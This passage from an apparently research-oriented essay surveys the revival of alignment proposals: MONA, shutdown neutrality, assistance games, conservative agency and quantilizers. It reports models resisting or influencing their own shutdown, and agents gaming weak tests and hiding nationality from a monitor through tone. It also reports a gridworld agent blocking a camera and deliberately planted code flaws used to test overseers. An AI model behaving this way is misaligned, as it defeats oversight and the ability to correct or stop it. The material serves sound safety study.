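The grants above were publicly announced, but AI companies did much of the work on debate and rarely publish what they spend on a particular line of safety research. OpenAI says it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety but gives no figure, so it is unclear how its $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project (the £5.6 million above) compares with its own budget.

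Every large public programme came after the research restarted, but a rise in company budgets could have helped restart it. OpenAI paid for the human debates in 2019 and the work on model-written critiques in 2022. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was a new source of money and jobs for safety researchers shortly before its 2022 sandwiching experiment. It is difficult to say whether new money came before the revival without the companies' staffing records or internal budgets from 2020 to 2022.

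The difference between general and earmarked funding is also less clear inside a company. An outside funder writes down what a grant is for. But a company can raise general funding to build AI products, and a manager can then effectively earmark some of it for debate research by assigning four engineers to that work for a year.

General funding doesn't explain the timing of the revivals. OpenAI and Ought both had money during the years when little was being published on debate. Funding was necessary, since researchers need salaries and most of the experiments needed paid participants or access to models, but the same is true of nearly all research. No single funder was indispensable, because universities, companies and philanthropists all paid for experiments.

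The revival's first experiments seem unlikely to have needed a large increase in general funding, although the growth of Anthropic and of philanthropic grants is consistent with such a need. The 2022 studies were small. They needed some writers, online workers and a reading test that the same group had already built, all of which a modest university budget could cover. More funding may have mattered for later experiments.

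Funding probably matters most for research that cheap models can't do, such as large experiments with human judges. An average Alignment Project award, if spent on nothing else, would pay £125 for each of the roughly 3,600 sessions needed to detect a four-point gain in accuracy. With enough money, researchers could hire many more debaters and judges and finish in months instead of years.

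## Do other old proposals show the same pattern?

It is hard to tell from the history of debate alone which conditions a revival needs, because capable models, better tasks and new funding all arrived within a few years of each other. Other neglected proposals may have been revived without one of these conditions, though debate could still have needed it. At least four other ideas were revived in new experiments between 2024 and 2026, two of them in simple game worlds with no language model.

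### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, four years before he co-wrote the debate paper, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly, whatever the action's eventual result. Suppose an assistant is booking a holiday. If its reward comes from the traveller's rating after the trip, it can increase that reward by influencing the rating, perhaps by hiding bad reviews from her. If she instead approves or rejects each booking when the assistant proposes it, a trick that only works later adds nothing to the reward.

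At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this into a training method. They describe Christiano's proposal as having a similar aim, which they formalized for experiments. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training credits step i with its own reward r and with the rewards that follow, discounted by a factor γ:

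rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA drops the later rewards and adds aᵢ, the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on:

rᵢ + aᵢ

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. It received reward for correct tests, but not for tests that covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests, and its programs passed those but did badly on the researchers' hidden tests. With MONA, it received less reward during training but did better on the hidden tests.

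In another setting, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made each decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, summarising the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference, and the model did about as well as it could have without that information.

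The third setting was a small grid in which the agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a block fall in. Agents that plan far enough ahead learn to obstruct the camera's view and push in both blocks, but a MONA agent doesn't. This part of the study used a textbook algorithm and an example from 2015, so somebody could have run it years earlier.

MONA works only if the overseer judges the plan rather than its results. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a frozen model finished the task, the loan model went back to encoding nationality. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step tricks, and it stops an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate, such as the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the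 risks are still too small to justify the lost performance.

Christiano was not an author. The language tasks also lacked a real gap in ability. The loan monitor was the same kind of model as the agent, and the researchers had to tell the programming model that it was a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve.

### Corrigibility

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. In 2015, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked how to build a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Rewarding the agent for shutting down isn't enough, because it may then try to cause its own shutdown.

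Several theorems about this problem assume that the agent has complete preferences, meaning that it either prefers one of any two outcomes or values them exactly equally. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposed dropping that assumption. Thornley's agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. If it can choose when to shut down, it picks a time at random and then does as well as possible in the time it has. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, such an agent never gives anything up to change how likely shutdown is at any given time.

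To train this behaviour, researchers put the agent in the same situation many times. Each time, it earns the share of the best possible score for the length it chose, multiplied by a discount that gets harsher as it repeats that length. Always choosing the longer run therefore earns less than mixing the two. They measure the mixing with

neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that always makes the same choice scores 0.

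The first experiment, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024), involved no language model. It trained simple agents to collect coins in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, and in April reported near-maximum neutrality for a language model. They later found that some of their language-model results were partly due to the order of the options, and they repeated the experiment with four open models, showing the options in random order. Their October 2026 update reports neutrality between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after conventional fine-tuning.

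A harder test asked whether the models would pay to influence their shutdown, which their training had not covered. In one question, a model is summarising a legal case. There is a 65% chance that shutdown comes early, when the summary would score 3, and a 35% chance that it comes late, when the summary would score 9. The model can change these chances to 25% and 75%, but the effort costs it two points either way. The expected scores without and with this action are

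0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.10

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.50

A model that maximizes its expected score takes the action to influence its shutdown, while a neutral one refuses because the action lowers its score no matter when shutdown comes. After conventional fine-tuning, the four models took such actions in 86% to 98% of their answers. The new training reduced this to 66% to 93%. When the possible gain was small, the rate fell further, and two of the models took the action in just under half of their answers.

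*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026) argues that neutrality sacrifices too much. In its example, an agent in a gridworld can press a button that adds three steps to a two-step run and brings more coins within reach. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. The paper compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which says that whether or not you go to jail, you would be richer if you hadn't paid. That argument ignores the effect of paying on whether you go to jail.

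Cullen and colleagues measure an agent's usefulness only against the best it could have done in the time it chose, and they accept that this isn't the ordinary measure. They didn't reward the total score because that would teach agents to prefer longer runs, the preference they want to remove. They plan to test how well neutral agents do by the ordinary measure. By their own measure, their agents did 11% to 17% better than conventionally trained ones on new gridworlds, perhaps because choosing at random made them less likely to overfit.

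The two sides also disagree about how badly future systems might behave. The critique points out that an agent that doesn't do everything people want may still respect an urgent request to stop. If it cares at all about what people want, it has a reason to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. But Cullen and colleagues intend neutrality as a failsafe for agents whose other preferences have gone wrong. Such an agent might not care what people want, in which case the critique's argument is much weaker.

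None of the four authors from 2015 took part in these experiments. Cullen and colleagues thank two programmes, the Future Impact Group and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, for helping to start the project, but don't say whether the help included money. Research on shutdown had never stopped completely. Cullen and colleagues' review of earlier work includes proposals from 2016, 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2022, but it names only two proposals besides their own that had been validated experimentally. The revival was mainly in testing, which has continued with *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning recorded runs of AI agents into shutdown tests.

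### Assistance games

The idea that an agent should treat a request to stop as information is part of a larger proposal called the assistance game, in which a person and an AI assistant share a goal that only the person knows at first. The assistant has to infer the goal from what she does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell described such games in 2016, two years after another group introduced a similar idea under a different name. Experiments in the following years stayed small, usually with ten or fewer possible goals.

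*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tried the idea in an environment based on Minecraft, a game in which players build things from blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the plan. Both gain a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose one for a mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the assistant can't consider them one by one.

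A standard learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then adapted AlphaZero, the system whose self-play had inspired the training method for debate. AlphaZero chooses a move by simulating what could follow, which requires the rules and a definition of winning. An assistance game doesn't give the assistant the goal or the person's next action, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict both and used the predictions in the simulations.

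The assistant also needed somebody to practise with, so the researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, trained a model to imitate them, and gave it some ability to plan. This model needed about 245 actions to build a house alone. With the new assistant it needed 179, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. An assistant that had learned by imitating an expert saved only about four actions per house.

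The researchers then tested the assistants with real people, who rated the new one 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when they built alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

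Two of the original authors, Dragan and Russell, worked on this study. Open Philanthropy supported it through a grant to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, and the US National Science Foundation also contributed. The acknowledgements don't show whether either funder intended to support work on assistance games.

Laidlaw and colleagues used no language models in their Minecraft experiment, but language models were part of the reason for doing it. They present assistance games as an alternative to training chat assistants on human ratings, because raters can be fooled into rewarding unhelpful answers. They also sketch a future version in which one language model plays a person with a task, another learns to help, and a third judges whether the task is complete. They might have had less reason to build the Minecraft version if chat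 assistants had not succeeded.

### Conservative agency

A robot that has instructions to cross a room quickly may knock over a vase, because nobody included the vase in its goal. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone. In 2020, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a general substitute called attainable utility preservation. The agent pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, even though it isn't pursuing them:

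penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a₀)|

Here Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could still do at goal i after action a, and a₀ is a safe default such as doing nothing. The agent maximizes its reward minus the penalty, which the designer scales and multiplies by a number λ. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

The method requires calculating the best achievable result for every extra goal, and early work on it used simple reinforcement learning. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the penalty but replaced these calculations with scores that language models give to each proposed action. They also stopped fixing λ in advance. After each action, they change it according to

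λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where ℓₜ is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, α is the rate of harmful actions that the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the change. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel out one harmful one, which corresponds to the target of one in twenty.

For their main test, the researchers took 300 real software problems and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three solutions to each, ranging from a minimal one, which was the safe default, to a thorough one. About half the time, they secretly told it to put a security flaw in the thorough solution. The overseers were ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each of which saw the proposed change and four randomly chosen files.

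| Rule for choosing a solution | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal one | 0% | 12.0% |
| Overseers, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Overseers, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough one | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The formula guarantees a rate of flaws near the target in the long run, even with poor overseers, because λ keeps rising after failures until the agent falls back on the default. The amount of useful work that survives is therefore more informative. Someone who ignored the overseers and used the thorough solution on a random one in eleven problems would also expect flaws 5% of the time, and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. The overseers improved on that by less than one percentage point, or two or three problems out of 300.

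The results were better in a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices in such games. With a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% of choices to 12.7%, and the agent lost no reward. Here the overseers apparently did help the agent find actions that were both safe and useful.

Turner was not an author of the 2026 work. Overman and Bayati took the form of the penalty from the 2020 method but applied it to a newer problem. The 2020 method was meant to prevent accidental side effects, while the 2026 version lets weak overseers restrain a stronger agent that may be working against them.

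### Eliciting latent knowledge, and two possible non-revivals

In 2021, Christiano's Alignment Research Center set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows. Suppose a system guards a diamond, and a thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera. The system may know that the diamond is gone, while a person watching the screen still sees it. Training the system to give answers that people rate as correct might teach it to describe what they would see instead of what it knows.

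Researchers have since tested related methods on "quirky" models, which they train to give wrong answers in certain circumstances. They know when such a model is unreliable, so they can check whether a method detects it. *Black-box make-AI-solve-it*, a page from an online review of alignment research, lists one such study, by David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose. This idea appeared after GPT-3, so researchers didn't have to wait years for language models, and it had little time to be neglected. It is better evidence of how an idea develops when models already exist than of how old ideas are revived.

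Two older proposals may never have come back. One is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. An agent that always picks the action with the highest score is likely to pick one whose score is wrong. A quantilizer instead starts with a source of ordinary actions, such as things a person might do, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, so

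expected harm ≤ (expected harm of ordinary actions) / q

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best tenth of ordinary actions, so it can cause at most ten times as much harm on average as someone who chose among those actions without ranking them. Language models make this easy to try, because a developer could sample a hundred answers, score them, and pick at random from the best ten. Farquhar and colleagues mention quantilizers as related work but didn't test them.

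Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. Under this proposal, an AI system would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish to be. Nobody has the right answers to check the system's conclusions against, and it's hard to think of a small version of the task where someone would have them.

Nobody has established that quantilizers or coherent extrapolated volition are dormant. Researchers may be publishing on them under other names, just as they tested something close to approval-directed agents under the name MONA. If quantilizers are dormant, then capable models and an obvious way to run experiments aren't enough to revive a proposal. If coherent extrapolated volition is dormant, that would fit the explanation that a proposal needs something researchers can measure.

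### Comparing the cases

In the table, a "real gap" means the supervisor knows less than the system or is less capable, and a "usable score" means a number that shows whether the method worked. The last two columns refer to the later experiments. For the two proposals that may not have been revived, the table shows which conditions are available to anyone who wants to work on them.

| Proposal and later work | Revived? | Capable language models | Language task with a real gap | Usable score | Original author took part | Earmarked funding |
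|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agents (Farquhar and colleagues) | Yes, in a related form | In two of three settings | No | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Corrigibility (Thornley and colleagues; Cullen and colleagues) | Yes, as experiments | No in 2024, yes in 2026 | No | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Assistance games (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Yes, on a larger scale | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
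| Conservative agency (Overman and Bayati) | Yes, for a new purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose) | Hardly dormant | Yes | Unknown | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Quantilizers | Unknown | Available | Available | Available | Unknown | Unknown |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Unknown | Available | None obvious | None obvious | Unknown | Unknown |

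The row for assistance games and the first corrigibility experiment both count against the claim that revivals always need language models or tasks in language. They don't show that debate could have been revived without language models, because placing blocks and collecting coins require no arguments, whereas testing debate between machines requires a system that can argue. The comparison suggests that each proposal needs systems that can play the roles it describes. For debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, these are mostly roles in a conversation. For assistance games, a good planning algorithm was enough.

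Assistance games also show that a proposal can need something other than a more capable model. AlphaZero dates from 2017, so the basic search method was available for most of the time that experiments stayed small. Laidlaw and colleagues still had to work out how to use it when the goal is hidden, and how to build a realistic simulated person. They trained the simulated person on little data, so a lack of data probably wasn't the main obstacle.

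Three of the four revivals, like the experiments on debate, are evidence that a revival doesn't need the proposal's original author. Approval-directed agents, corrigibility and assistance games were all revived without a language task in which the supervisor really knew less than the model, so revivals in general don't need one. In an assistance game, the assistant is the one that knows less, because it has to find out a goal the person already knows. A supervisor who knows less matters for proposals about supervision, but there is no reason to expect one in proposals about shutdown or side effects.

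The funding column contains no counterexample, but a grant to a research centre may not have funded the project that acknowledges it, and companies rarely publish what they spend on one method. The scores column has no counterexample either, but this is weaker support than it seems, because all four revivals were experiments and nearly every machine-learning experiment reports a score. A revival that consisted only of new theorems, like some of the work on debate, wouldn't need a score.

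### Fitting into existing training

Though the table doesn't show it, each of the four revivals turned an old idea into a change that developers could make to a system they already had or might soon have. MONA changes which rewards count towards a step, and the shutdown research changes the reward itself. Cullen and colleagues suggest that companies keep the training environments they already planned to use, let the agent affect how long it runs, and then apply the new reward. Overman and Bayati's overseers only affect which action an already trained agent takes.

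Developers have a reason to prefer such methods. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that powerful AI systems could plausibly exist by 2030. They therefore concentrate on safety measures they can easily add to current training. They acknowledge that other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt those would be ready in time.

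Turner and Dragan both co-wrote that plan, but its abstract doesn't mention assistance games or attainable utility preservation, and puts more weight on oversight, monitoring and access control. Hiring a researcher evidently doesn't guarantee that a laboratory will adopt the researcher's earlier idea. How well the idea fits the laboratory's methods may matter more.

This condition may partly explain why coherent extrapolated volition has no obvious successor, but it doesn't explain why quantilizers lack one too, since developers could add them to a language model in an afternoon. The condition is also easy to find in hindsight, because once researchers have turned an idea into an experiment on current systems, it will look as if it always suited those systems.

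### Choosing cases by their outcome

All four revivals are in the table because somebody published new experiments. This selection is a serious problem for any claim that a condition causes revivals, though it matters little in a search for counterexamples. If dozens of other proposals had a usable score but nobody returned to them, the table would omit them and overstate the condition's effect.

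Four cases are also too few for a shared feature to mean much. Suppose that 80% of all old proposals, revived or not, have a usable score. Four proposals picked at random would all have one about 41% of the time, so finding a score in all four revivals is weak evidence that a usable score helps a proposal get revived.

The conditions also arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. All four revivals date from 2024 or later, when language models were already in wide use, AI safety had more researchers and money than before, and computing was cheaper. The Minecraft experiment used no language model, but it took place in the same years and was partly a response to language models. A revival from before 2020, or one in a field that language models had barely affected, would help distinguish these influences.

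What counts as a revival is also partly a matter of judgment. Farquhar and colleagues took up an aim that resembles Christiano's, Overman and Bayati borrowed a formula, and work on shutdown and assistance games had continued on a small scale throughout. If a revival requires a long silence followed by work on the same proposal, perhaps none of the four qualifies. A definition loose enough to include any paper that borrows something from an old idea would add many more to the table.

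A fairer test would start from a list drawn up before the revivals, such as Hubinger's 2020 overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. For every later year, someone could record which conditions each proposal met and count the publications on it, including those that use a new name. This would give proposals that were not revived the same weight as those that were.
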